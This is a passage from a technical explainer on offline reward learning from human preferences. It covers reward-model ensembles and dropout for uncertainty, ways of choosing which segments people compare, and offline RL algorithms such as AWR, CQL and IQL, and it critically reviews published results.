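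| A | 1 | 11 | 1 | 7.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 12 | 2 | 7.1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 13 | 3 | 7.1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 10 | 4 | 4.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |

Without alignment, D has the lowest standard deviation, although it is the only state on which the members really disagree. A learner that takes the minimum would copy Member 1 and head for D. After alignment, D has the lowest minimum and the only non-zero spread, so a cautious learner would avoid it. The plain average ranks the states the same way in both cases, so a program can get good results from averaging and still go badly wrong once it uses the spread.

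*RewardUQ* handles this by adding a penalty during training on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, which pulls every member's average reward towards zero. It calls this step crucial and often overlooked. Raw rewards vary a lot between members of real ensembles. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), ten separately trained language reward models scored the same responses, and the median variance between them was above 3.81 on every dataset. The gap between the accepted and the rejected response also varied from model to model, so the models differed by more than a constant shift, and aligning their average rewards would remove only some of that variance.

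If the answers contain no errors, an ensemble member can keep lowering its loss by multiplying all its rewards by a larger number, so their final scale depends partly on how long training runs. The usual correction is to subtract each member's mean reward over a shared set of recorded states and divide by the standard deviation of its rewards over the same states.

However, dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how strong the person's preferences are. With β fixed, the scale of a member's rewards represents that strength, and the learner may be uncertain about it. If a member has fitted almost no pattern in the answers, its rewards will be nearly constant, and dividing them by their tiny standard deviation makes random variation look like strong preferences. It therefore makes sense to rescale members before averaging their rewards or taking their minimum across members,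 but not before computing predicted probabilities, which depend on the original scale but not on the offset.

### Dropout and shared backbones

Dropout trains one network instead of K. At each training step, it sets a random selection of the network's internal activations to zero. Researchers first used it to prevent overfitting. To estimate uncertainty, the program leaves dropout on after training and runs the same input through the network many times. Each pass zeroes a different random selection of activations, so it gives a slightly different reward. Shin and colleagues applied dropout to the last layer and used 30 passes.

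The spread in this case has a simple formula. Let q be the probability of dropping an activation, φ_j the activation of unit j and w_j its weight in the reward. With the standard rescaling, which divides the surviving activations by 1 − q, the variance of the reward is

q / (1 − q) × Σ_j (w_j φ_j)²

The number of comparisons doesn't appear in the expression for dropout's variance. More comparisons can change the variance by changing the weights and activations, but if training ends at the same network after 1,000 comparisons as after 10, the variance will be the same. A posterior would be much narrower after 1,000. Dropout can still show which inputs have more uncertain rewards than others, but the size of its variance depends heavily on q, which the programmer chooses.

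Another way to save computation is to train one large network, the backbone, and attach K small output networks called heads. All the heads receive the same features, so the ensemble needs little more computation than a single model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is an intermediate option. It gives each member a small set of trainable adjustments to every layer of a shared language model, so the members can also differ in their features.

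Last-layer dropout and shared heads leave out uncertainty about the backbone's features. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that last-layer dropout is clearly better than no uncertainty estimate, but gives only part of the benefit of a full ensemble or of dropout throughout the network.

### How many members

Shin and colleagues used seven networks to balance speed against accuracy in estimating disagreement. They tested other sizes on hopper-medium, a D4RL dataset of a simulated one-legged robot. The table gives the final policy's score under two rules for choosing questions, which the next section explains.

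| Method and question rule | Smallest setting | Default | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 3, 7 or 14, disagreement | 1,024.5 | 1,116.1 | 1,099.8 |
| Ensemble of 3, 7 or 14, information gain | 1,088.8 | 1,092.2 | 1,128.6 |
| Dropout with 15, 30 or 60 passes, disagreement | 1,034.3 | 1,054.3 | 1,062.3 |
| Dropout with 15, 30 or 60 passes, information gain | 1,064.3 | 1,116.6 | 1,087.0 |

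These results are weak evidence for using seven members, or any other number. Each score combines only three training runs, with no error bars, and the differences are small. The policy's score on this task is also a poor measure of an ensemble's quality, because a policy can score well without an informative reward. In a separate experiment on the same dataset, Shin and colleagues replaced every reward with the same constant and got an average score of 1,192.8, higher than any score in the table and higher than the 1,152.1 they got with the true reward. Coste and colleagues, working with language models, found a noticeable improvement from three members to four and usually very little from four to five.

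Statistical theory gives a clearer reason for caution about small ensembles. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the K members of an ensemble are independent draws from a Gaussian, the relative standard error of their sample variance is √(2/(K − 1)), which grows as K shrinks.

| Members or samples, K | 3 | 5 | 7 | 14 | 30 | 100 |
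|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error of the variance | 100% | 71% | 58% | 39% | 26% | 14% |

With five ensemble members and a true variance of 1, the measured variance will fall between about 0.1 and 2.8 in 95% of cases. If a learner subtracts a multiple of this variance from the reward, the penalty will therefore be very noisy, and a policy trained to maximize the penalized reward will tend to favor places where the measured variance happens to be too low.

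Small ensembles can also miss explanations of the data that only a minority of training runs learn. Hahami and colleagues give an example of ten reward models, of which eight give a suspect response a high score and two flag it. If one training run in five produces a model that flags the response, an ensemble of five will contain no such model 33% of the time. This may barely affect the ensemble's average, but it will harm any method that relies on the worst cases.

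Dropout and last-layer posteriors can produce hundreds of samples with little computation, which almost eliminates sampling error. But extra samples only give a more precise estimate of the distribution that the method assumes. If the network has the wrong features, a thousand dropout passes will estimate the variance of that distribution very accurately, but the distribution itself will still be wrong.

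### Shared error

Each ensemble member's error on an input has a part that all members share and a part specific to that member. Averaging the members' predictions reduces only the specific part, and their disagreement measures only that part. If every member overestimates a reward by about 2 and their predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the ensemble's error is about ten times its standard deviation, and adding more members won't correct the overestimate.

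Ensemble members can make the same error because they share an architecture and learn from the same set of comparisons. In the maze, suppose every comparison comes from the left-hand side, where moving counter-clockwise means moving downward. The robot's vertical velocity is one of the network's four inputs, while motion round the maze is a more complicated combination of position and velocity. All seven networks may therefore learn the simpler rule and reward downward motion everywhere. They would then agree with one another on the right-hand side, where the robot should move upwards, and all be wrong. Random starts create disagreement only where neither the data nor the architecture favours one rule. Here the data fit both rules, but the architecture favours the simpler one.

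A shared backbone makes this worse, because if it maps two different states to the same features, every head has to give them the same reward, and the heads can't disagree about which one is better. All members also inherit any systematic mistake in the person's answers and any false assumption about how people choose, such as assuming that people compare summed reward when they judge by regret. Bootstrapping doesn't solve these problems, because every resampled dataset contains the same mistakes.

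Coste and colleagues argue that taking the minimum of the members' reward estimates prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. Suppose each of five members has a 50% chance of overestimating the reward for some behaviour. All five will do so about 3% of the time if their errors are independent, but 50% of the time if their errors are identical. Real ensembles fall somewhere in between. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found only a weak correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its actual error on synthetic comparisons of text summaries, though the correlation was stronger in larger ensembles.

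Using different architectures, features or pre-trained models can make the ensemble members' errors less similar, but it also makes the members harder to align. Collecting new comparisons from the region where the errors occur is a more reliable way to correct them. A learner that selects comparisons by disagreement is unlikely to choose any where the members agree, so the program should also ask the person some randomly chosen questions.

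### Choosing a method

Zhou and Biyik (2026) make the most direct comparison for offline control in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. They tested a five-member ensemble, dropout, a Laplace approximation, last-layer MCMC and their own method, PreferenceEKF, on 12 D4RL tasks with 60 simulated, noisy answers each. PreferenceEKF first trains a small network briefly and finds the 200 directions that best capture how its weights moved. It then keeps a Gaussian distribution over those directions and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Each update uses only the newest answer, while the other methods retrain on all of them.

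PreferenceEKF predicted held-out preferences at least as well as the other methods, and it ran about five times as fast as the ensemble and over 40 times as fast as last-layer MCMC. The ensemble used five samples and the other methods used 100, but PreferenceEKF still did better than the others when every method used five. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the average reward from each method, the policies performed about equally well, and as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. Better uncertainty estimates did not improve the policies, perhaps partly because the estimates affected only the choice of questions and because several D4RL tasks are not very sensitive to the reward.

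Shin and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout, but their results don't establish which represents uncertainty better. When they chose questions by disagreement and trained policies with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which favours recorded actions that turned out well, the ensemble scored higher on all five of the tasks they had selected as good tests of reward learning. In the medium-sized maze, the ensemble scored 86.4 and dropout 52.6, where 100 is the score with the true reward. The two reward models predicted held-out preferences in that maze almost equally well, with accuracies of 78.3% for the ensemble and 79.5% for dropout. With conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its estimates for actions outside the recordings, dropout scored higher in the small maze, by 102.3 to 54.8. Each score comes from only three runs, so the differences could be due to chance or the policy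 algorithm rather than the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

For large models, the quality of the features matters more than the choice of method. *RewardUQ* tested an ensemble of heads on a shared backbone, LoRA ensembles, dropout and a Bayesian last layer. The Bayesian last layer ranked highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on one dataset. Both did much better on a language model already trained extensively on human preferences than on a general-purpose model, where they did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, which also adjusted the model's internal features. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found that dropout and ensembles usually helped to identify reliable scores, but not consistently across its three datasets.

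A last-layer posterior isn't always faster to compute than an ensemble. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a last-layer Laplace approximation for a robot policy with 550 million weights took about five hours to fit each time. An ensemble of two models took less time to train, and its uncertainty tracked the robot's success rate much better. The experiment used a policy rather than a reward model, but the result is a reason not to assume that the last layer contains most of the uncertainty.

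A full ensemble is the sensible default for the small reward networks common in offline control. Seven copies of the maze network have about 1.2 million weights in total, which is tiny by current standards, and with only 15 answers the features are at least as uncertain as the last layer. Five to ten members are enough to estimate an average reward or roughly rank questions. An objective that depends on the worst few per cent of reward functions needs far more samples, which PreferenceEKF or a last-layer posterior can supply. Fitting a last-layer posterior to each of several separately trained networks would cover uncertainty in both the features and the last layer with a moderate amount of computation.

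With a large pre-trained model, a Bayesian last layer is a good choice if the model's features are already suited to predicting human preferences, and a small LoRA ensemble is safer if they aren't. Dropout is most useful when a trained network already includes it and a rough ranking of cases by uncertainty is enough. It is a poor basis for a penalty that depends on the exact size of the variance.

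## Choosing which recorded segments people should compare

Once a learner has several plausible reward functions, it can ask the person to compare pairs of segments on which those functions make different predictions. The aim is to reduce uncertainty about the reward function with fewer questions, before policy training begins. Choosing questions this way doesn't make the final policy more cautious.

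OPRL chooses segments by pool-based active learning, which selects each question from a pool of candidate pairs. It first has people compare a few random pairs and trains an ensemble on their answers. It then scores each remaining pair by how informative the answer should be, has people compare the highest-scoring pair, retrains the ensemble and repeats.

In the small maze, Shin and colleagues started with 5 random pairs and added one chosen pair per round. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose state consists of 17 numbers, they started with 50 pairs and added 10 per round.

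A million recorded steps cut into 50-step segments give 20,000 segments and about 200 million possible pairs. However, scoring a pair only requires adding up predicted rewards, and a graphics processor can do this for many pairs at once. The program can also stop searching at any time and use the best pair found so far.

### Disagreement and information gain

One of OPRL's two ways to score a pair of segments is disagreement, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the share of reward functions that give the first segment the higher return. Disagreement is 0 when all the reward functions agree and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly.

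Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward function. It equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

I = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ_k H(p_k), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Here p_k is ensemble member k's predicted probability that the person will prefer the first segment, and p̄ is the average over the ensemble. The entropy H measures how unpredictable the answer is. It is 0 when the answer is certain and 0.69 nats, or one bit, when both answers are equally likely. The first term measures the total unpredictability of the answer, and the second measures the part that comes from noise in the person's choices. If every reward function predicts a 50% chance, the two terms are equal and the gain is zero, so the learner avoids questions whose answers would be pure noise.

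In the earlier three-candidate example, the probabilities after the first answer were 0.39 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.47 for C. The table shows the scores of four possible second questions, with these probabilities as weights instead of 1/K. The first number in each feature difference is extra progress round the maze, and the second is extra time near a wall. A candidate that gives both segments the same return counts as half a vote for each.

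| Feature difference | Prediction of A | Prediction of B | Prediction of C | Disagreement | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.056 |
| (1, 1) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.028 |
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.014 |
| (1, −1), repeated | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.097 |

For (0, 1), the average prediction is 0.42, with an entropy of 0.6818. The average entropy of the three predictions is 0.6253, so the gain is about 0.056. The gain for (1, 0) is a quarter as large because A and C, the two most probable candidates, make the same prediction.

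Repeating the original question has the highest information gain because the Bradley-Terry model treats each answer as independent. But a person who saw the same two clips again would probably repeat their earlier answer, so the program should remove each pair from the pool after using it.

Disagreement ignores the size of the predicted gap in return. Suppose four members of a seven-member ensemble predict a gap of 0.1 in favour of one segment, and three predict a gap of 0.1 in favour of the other. The disagreement is 0.24, almost the maximum, but every member gives each segment a close to even chance of being preferred, and the information gain is only 0.001 nats. Now suppose that, for a second pair, six members predict a gap of 3 in favour of one segment and the seventh predicts a gap of 3 in favour of the other. The disagreement falls to 0.12, but the information gain rises to 0.28 nats.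 A learner that ranks pairs by disagreement would therefore choose the first pair, although the second is far more informative.

With seven members, disagreement can take only four values (0, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.24), so many pairs will tie for first place. Methods that can draw hundreds of reward functions from a posterior, such as Zhou and Biyik's PreferenceEKF, give finer rankings. Unlike information gain, disagreement doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, which comparisons determine poorly. If training has made the rewards so large that every member is nearly certain of its prediction, the second term in the formula is close to zero, and the two measures rank pairs in the same order.

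### Chosen questions against random ones

Shin and colleagues compared these measures with random questions on five D4RL tasks where a constant reward gives clearly worse results than the true one. They simulated error-free answers and trained policies with AWR. They ran five rounds of chosen questions on the small maze, ten each on the medium maze and Flow-Merge (a simulation of traffic joining a motorway), and fifteen on HalfCheetah. Each score averages three training runs, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

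| Task | Random | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze (Maze2D-Umaze) | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze (Maze2D-Medium) | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Flow-Merge | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

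Choosing questions by ensemble disagreement beat choosing them at random on four of five tasks. Shin and colleagues conclude that it won on all five, but on Flow-Merge random questions scored 110.1 and disagreement scored 89.0. Disagreement also did better on ten of eleven further D4RL tasks, though in most of those the choice of reward makes little difference to the policy. Dropout scored below random questions in nine of its ten results, so choosing questions with a poor estimate of uncertainty may be worse than choosing them at random.

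Three runs per score are too few to establish differences of this size. Shin and colleagues also report an interquartile mean, which gives less weight to unusually good or bad runs. By that measure, choosing questions by disagreement beats choosing them at random by only 0.8 points in the medium maze, down from 14.8, and by 6.7 in the small maze, down from 15.3. The percentages for the kitchen robot are especially unstable because the policy trained on the true reward has a raw score of only about 0.3.

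The results also depend on the policy algorithm. When Shin and colleagues used CQL instead of AWR, random questions scored higher than disagreement in both the small maze (87.0 versus 54.8) and the medium maze (41.1 versus 33.1). Information gain scored 100.4 and 115.4 in the same mazes. These reversals make it hard to recommend either disagreement or information gain from policy scores.

There is more consistent evidence that choosing questions improves the reward model itself. In all six tasks that Shin and colleagues checked, the ensemble trained on high-disagreement pairs predicted held-out preferences better after ten rounds than one trained on random pairs. Its accuracy was 78.3% against 68.6% in the medium maze, and 88.1% against 84.1% on Flow-Merge, although its policy scored lower on Flow-Merge. The lower score may be due to chance, but a reward model can also improve in ways that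 don't affect which policy is best.

An ensemble's disagreement is not very informative until the ensemble has been trained on some answers. After five rounds in the medium maze, accuracy was 65.0% with pairs chosen by disagreement and 64.6% with random pairs. On HalfCheetah, Shin and colleagues found that disagreement helped most when they began with 50 random questions. They suggest that 25 were too few to train a useful first ensemble, and that 100 were enough to learn a good reward without choosing any further questions.

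Asking several questions per round reduces retraining but can waste answers. The ten highest-scoring pairs in a HalfCheetah round are all scored by the same ensemble, so they may all test the same uncertainty, and the first answer could make the other nine redundant. Requiring the pairs in a batch to differ from one another can reduce this problem.

### Questions for real people

Shin and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which six people taught the learner a goal in the medium maze. The ensemble couldn't retrain quickly enough between questions, so each person first answered 100 random questions. The program then trained on 15 of those answers, chosen either at random or by one of OPRL's measures. The measures therefore had no influence on which questions people saw.

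| Answers available | Random | Ensemble disagreement | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from one person, average of six people | 119.75 | 117.25 | 134.6 |
| 600 from all six people | 122.5 | 122.6 | 134.6 |

These are raw scores, not percentages. Random selection did better for four of the six people, disagreement did better for one, and the two methods scored about the same for the sixth. The six individual scores for disagreement average 117.75, slightly above the published 117.25. Shin and colleagues argue that careful selection matters more in a larger pool, and that this explains why disagreement caught up when they combined everyone's answers. Their explanation is plausible, but a 0.1-point lead is not evidence for it.

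The study is more encouraging about whether the method can learn from people at all. An average of 119.75 is about 83 on the earlier experiment's percentage scale, compared with 71.6 for random questions with error-free simulated answers. People are unlikely to answer better than a program that makes no mistakes, so most of this difference probably comes from variation between training runs. All six people also successfully taught the counter-clockwise orbit.

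Uncertain pairs can be hard for people to judge. This problem doesn't arise with simulated answers, because the program can always identify the better segment, however small the difference. With β = 1, a person facing a gap of 0.1 picks the better segment only 52% of the time. *CLARIFY* (2025) addresses this problem in offline learning. It trains a network to represent each segment as a point, placing segments that people can easily tell apart far from each other and ambiguous ones close together. It then uses these distances to favour pairs that people can judge clearly.

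*SENIOR* (2025) warns that selection by uncertainty can produce clips in which the robot hardly moves, or two clips that look alike. It instead chooses segments that contain plenty of movement and differ in their direction of motion. Such filters can exclude subtle differences that the person may care about, such as how gently a robot puts down a glass. A program could instead offer a "can't tell" option and record how often people use it.

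### Asking only about what affects the policy

Both OPRL measures treat all uncertainty about rewards as worth reducing. Yang and colleagues object that this wastes questions on behaviour the agent will never choose. In their example, an agent has four actions. Actions 1 and 2 end the episode with unknown rewards between −1 and 1. Actions 3 and 4 have a known immediate reward of zero but lead to states with a high future return, say 10. Comparing actions 1 and 2 would reveal a lot about the reward function, but the best policy takes neither, whatever the answer.

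Their method, OPRIDE, therefore measures disagreement between value functions, which estimate the return from a state onwards. It trains several reward functions on resampled comparisons, then uses an offline reinforcement learning algorithm to train a value function V for each. For two of these value functions, i and j, it looks for the pair of segments A and B with the largest value of

|[V_i(A) − V_j(A)] − [V_i(B) − V_j(B)]|

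Suppose one value function gives A a value of 8 and B a value of 3, while the other gives them 4 and 6. The score is |(8 − 4) − (3 − 6)| = 7, because the functions disagree about both which segment is better and the size of the gap. If the second function had given them 18 and 13, the score would be zero, because both values would be 10 higher than the first function's and the differences would cancel. In the four-action example, both functions would value the starting state at about 10, since the agent can always take action 3 or 4, so the unknown rewards of actions 1 and 2 would barely affect the score.

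Yang and colleagues tested this on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each dataset held 1,000 trajectories, of which 50 came from a noisy version of a competent scripted controller. The other 950 came from a version that also took a random action 80% of the time. The learner received simulated answers to ten questions about 50-step segments. The table compares three ways of choosing the questions, with scores averaged over five runs. All three used OPRIDE's discount rule when training the policy, so only the questions differed.

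| Task | Random | Reward disagreement | Value disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Button press over a wall | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Door closing | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Tap closing | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Peg insertion | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Reaching | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Sweeping | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 56.8 | 83.5 |

Reward disagreement did no better on average than random questions, while value disagreement did better on every task. This is the clearest evidence that the target of the questions matters. Peg insertion and sweeping account for most of the improvement, and without them the averages are 72.8 for random questions and 85.4 for value disagreement. The selection of tasks also favours OPRIDE. In a wider comparison of complete methods on 24 Meta-World tasks, OPRIDE ranked first on all seven tasks used here, but at least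 one other method beat it on five of the other 17.

The wider comparison included Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), an earlier method that also looks for questions that separate candidate policies. On ten of the tasks, IDRL averaged 57.0, OPRL 30.4 and OPRIDE 65.3, although the ten scores listed for OPRIDE average 67.3. On AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze, IDRL averaged 52.8, OPRL 27.1 and OPRIDE 56.8. Much of the gain over OPRL may therefore come from choosing questions that separate policies, rather than from OPRIDE's particular formula. However, the methods also differ in other ways, and the paper says the OPRL runs used ten questions in total but describes a procedure that would use only four.

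OPRIDE's performance usually improved with more than ten questions, but the gains eventually levelled off. On a hammering task, its score rose from 50.3 with 10 questions to 75.9 with 20 and 79.1 with 30, then only to 79.9 with 100. Yang and colleagues also recruited 15 people to compare clips from five Atari games, with each person answering 50 questions per game. OPRIDE scored highest in all five games, including 256.7 in Breakout against 125.9 for OPRL. The method can therefore work with human answers, but the experiment compared complete methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of how the questions were chosen.

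Computation time is a practical obstacle. OPRIDE trains its value functions for 100,000 steps before choosing its tenth question, while a person needs only a few seconds to answer. Yang and colleagues keep the total to about an hour per task, partly by using only two reward functions, which share all but the last layer of their network. An hour of computing is reasonable, but a person can't be expected to wait that long to answer ten questions, so a real system would probably have to ask several people in turn or collect answers in batches.

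In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also criticise earlier selection methods for largely ignoring how good the behaviour is. They give higher scores to pairs that combine high predicted reward with high uncertainty, and they rank candidates across all the stored data instead of a small random batch. An offline learner could compute this score without training a value function for each reward function. However, their agent acts in its environment while it learns, so their results don't show how well the score would work on fixed recordings.

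### Comparing simulated behaviour

Every method so far that works from fixed recordings can only ask people to compare segments from those recordings. This is a serious limitation if the recorded segments never isolate the feature that matters. Pace and colleagues illustrate it with a five-state problem called the Star MDP, where every recorded trajectory passes through the same bad state. When a person compares two of these trajectories, the penalty for that state appears in both returns and largely cancels, so the learner gets little information about how bad the state is. It also has no recording of the better route that avoids the state.

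Their method, Sim-OPRL, creates the missing comparison in a model of the environment. Before asking any questions, it trains five transition models on resampled recordings. It then does the following for each question or batch of questions.

1. Train five reward models on resampled comparisons.
2. For each reward model, find the policy with the highest return in the simulated environment, after a penalty for actions whose results the transition models disagree about.
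3. Simulate ten trajectories with each of these five policies.
4. Pick two trajectories from different policies for which the reward models' predicted preference probabilities differ the most, and ask the person to compare them.

Each of the five policies would be best if its reward model were correct, so the answer helps decide between policies the learner might use. The penalty in step 2 keeps the simulation close to what the recordings support. In the Star MDP, performance fell when Pace and colleagues removed this penalty. It also fell when they compared any two candidate policies instead of the two whose comparison was most uncertain.

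The next table shows how many simulated answers each method needed, averaged over six runs, to come within 20 points of the best possible return on a 100-point scale. The last column is for a method that tries its policies in the real environment, which an offline learner can't do.

| Environment | Random recordings | Most uncertain recordings | Sim-OPRL | Real environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
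| Star MDP | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |

Sim-OPRL needed the fewest answers of the three offline methods in every case. The difference was larger in a simulator of patients with sepsis, where Sim-OPRL needed 225 answers and choosing the most uncertain recordings took 642. The method with access to the real environment needed only 75, which gives a rough idea of how many extra answers an imperfect model requires.

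Sim-OPRL's advantage may come partly from searching more pairs. To save computation, Pace and colleagues picked the most uncertain recorded pair from only 45 candidates for each question, while five policies with ten trajectories each provide up to 1,000 simulated pairs. With 30 questions each on the random HalfCheetah data, Sim-OPRL scored 49 and choosing the most uncertain recorded pairs scored 47, a difference well within the margin of error. Choosing recorded pairs at random scored 17. On data from better policies, Sim-OPRL's lead over choosing the most uncertain recorded pairs grew to between six and eight points.

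In these experiments, choosing uncertain recordings usually required about 35% to 40% fewer answers than choosing random ones, whereas Yang and colleagues found no average benefit from choosing by reward disagreement. The number of questions is a likely reason for the difference. Yang and colleagues allowed ten, which gives little basis for estimating an ensemble's uncertainty, while most tasks in Pace and colleagues' study took dozens. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports that random selection remains a strong baseline for comparisons of language model responses. Starting with random questions is therefore sensible. Random questions asked later to catch shared errors can also serve as a fair test set.

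Simulated questions have an added advantage in medicine, because experts can compare synthetic patient histories without seeing real records. In the Sim-OPRL experiments, however, the answers came from the true reward function, so no person judged the simulated trajectories. A clinician who sees an implausible recovery may reject it as unrealistic, or may prefer it and teach the learner to pursue an outcome that the treatment can't produce. The penalty for uncertain transitions makes this less likely only if the transition models' predictions differ where they are wrong. Like an ensemble of reward models, they can all make the same mistake.

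## Training the policy on recorded data with learned rewards

After the last question is answered, the learner has a reward model that can score any state and action, and a large set of recordings without rewards. The program runs every recorded transition through the reward model and stores the score with it, a step called relabelling. In the small maze, a model trained on 15 comparisons labels a million transitions this way. The labelled recordings have the same form as data with true rewards, so any offline reinforcement learning algorithm can train on them.

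OPRL uses its reward distribution to choose which comparisons to ask people for, but it trains the policy on one reward label per transition. Suppose the ensemble members score one transition between 0.9 and 1.1 and another between −3 and 5, and both sets of scores average 1. If the label is the average, both transitions are labeled 1. This loses nothing if the learner only maximizes expected return, as Ramachandran and Amir's proof implies. But the labels no longer show that the second transition might be worth −3, so the policy can't learn to avoid it for that reason. Any protection against uncertain rewards during policy training then has to come from the offline algorithm, and these algorithms were designed for a different problem.

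### Why ordinary Q-learning fails

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It moves each estimate towards a target:

r(s, a) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

The maximum covers every action available in the next state s′, including actions never recorded in that state. The network outputs values for these actions, but no data constrain those values.

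Suppose the maze robot reaches a junction. Turning left ends the episode with a reward of 3. Turning right gives no reward and leads to a corridor, where every recorded robot drove straight on and finished with a reward of 2. The robot could also swerve into the corridor wall, but no recorded robot did this. Swerving is worth 0, and the network happens to estimate its value as 10. With γ = 0.9, this estimate spreads as follows.

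| Action | True value | Q-learning's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve in the corridor | 0 | 10 |
| Turn right at the junction | 1.8 | 9 |
| Turn left at the junction | 3 | 3 |
| Approach the junction from one step earlier | 2.7 | 8.1 |

The resulting policy turns right and hits the wall. A robot that could practise would soon try turning right, receive no reward and correct the estimate. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains that offline training has no such correction. Taking the maximum of the estimates also tends to select overestimates. If ten unrecorded actions are all worth 0 and the network's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average.

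### Advantage-weighted regression

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) avoids the maximum altogether. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, reduce policy training to two supervised steps. The program first fits V(s), the average return that followed state s in the recordings. It then trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than average, by maximising the average over the recordings of

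exp([R(s, a) − V(s)] / T) × log π(a | s)

Here R(s, a) is the return that followed the action, the difference in brackets is the action's advantage, and T is the temperature. Peng and colleagues derive this formula by maximising the improvement over the policy μ that produced the recordings, subject to a limit on how far the new policy may move from μ. The solution is

π(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s) exp([R(s, a) − V(s)] / T)

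An action with zero probability under μ also has zero probability under the policy, which keeps the policy near the data. If the recordings contain two actions equally often, with advantages of +1 and −1, the policy picks the better one 60% of the time at T = 5, 88% at T = 1 and 98% at T = 0.5. Peng and colleagues also cap the weights, because a few very large ones can destabilise training.

Errors in the learned reward affect the policy exponentially. If wrong labels add 1 to an action's return, its odds against the other recorded actions are multiplied by 2.7 at T = 1 and by 7.4 at T = 0.5. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving T, and comparisons determine the scale of the reward poorly. If the learned rewards aren't normalised, the balance between imitation and improvement therefore depends partly on chance.

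In the formula, a reward error can at worst make the policy favour the worst recorded action. A real policy network can do slightly worse, because it can choose an action that isn't in the recordings. For example, if half the recordings steer left round an obstacle and half steer right, a network that outputs a single bell curve over steering angles may aim for the middle, towards the obstacle.

### Conservative Q-learning

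Conservative Q-learning (CQL) keeps Q-learning's target but adds a penalty. In a common version, the program minimises

ω × average of [log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)] + ½ × average squared distance from the target

where ω sets the strength of the penalty. The first term inside the brackets is a smooth version of the maximum, so it mostly pushes down whichever action has the highest estimate. The second term pushes recorded actions up. In the corridor, the swerve's estimate of 10 takes almost all of the downward push. No data hold it in place, so it keeps sinking. The squared distance anchors the recorded action near its target of 2, and the upward push on it fades as the swerve's estimate falls. Turning right is then worth about 1.8 again, and the robot turns left.

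Kumar and colleagues prove that if ω is large enough, the estimated value of a policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The guarantee applies to the policy's average over its actions, so the estimate for a single recorded action can still be too high. A simpler version without the upward push gives a lower bound on the value of every action, but such estimates tend to be far too low, according to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

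"True value" in this proof means the value under the rewards in the data. If the labels are 0.1 too high at every step and γ = 0.99, the values are 10 too high, and the proof's lower bound may be well above the return the person would assign. The penalty doesn't reduce this error, because the squared distance ties each recorded action's value to its label, so an overrated action keeps its inflated value and passes it back to earlier states. The penalty grows roughly in proportion to the Q-values, while the squared distance grows with their square, so doubling the learned rewards roughly halves the penalty's relative strength.

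### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) looks ahead without ever evaluating an unrecorded action. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, divide the work into three parts:

1. Fit V(s) to the Q-values of the recorded actions by expectile regression. This is ordinary regression except that the squared error has weight τ where Q is above V and 1 − τ where it is below.
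2. Fit Q(s, a) to r(s, a) + γV(s′).
3. Train the policy on the recorded actions with advantage weights, as in AWR.

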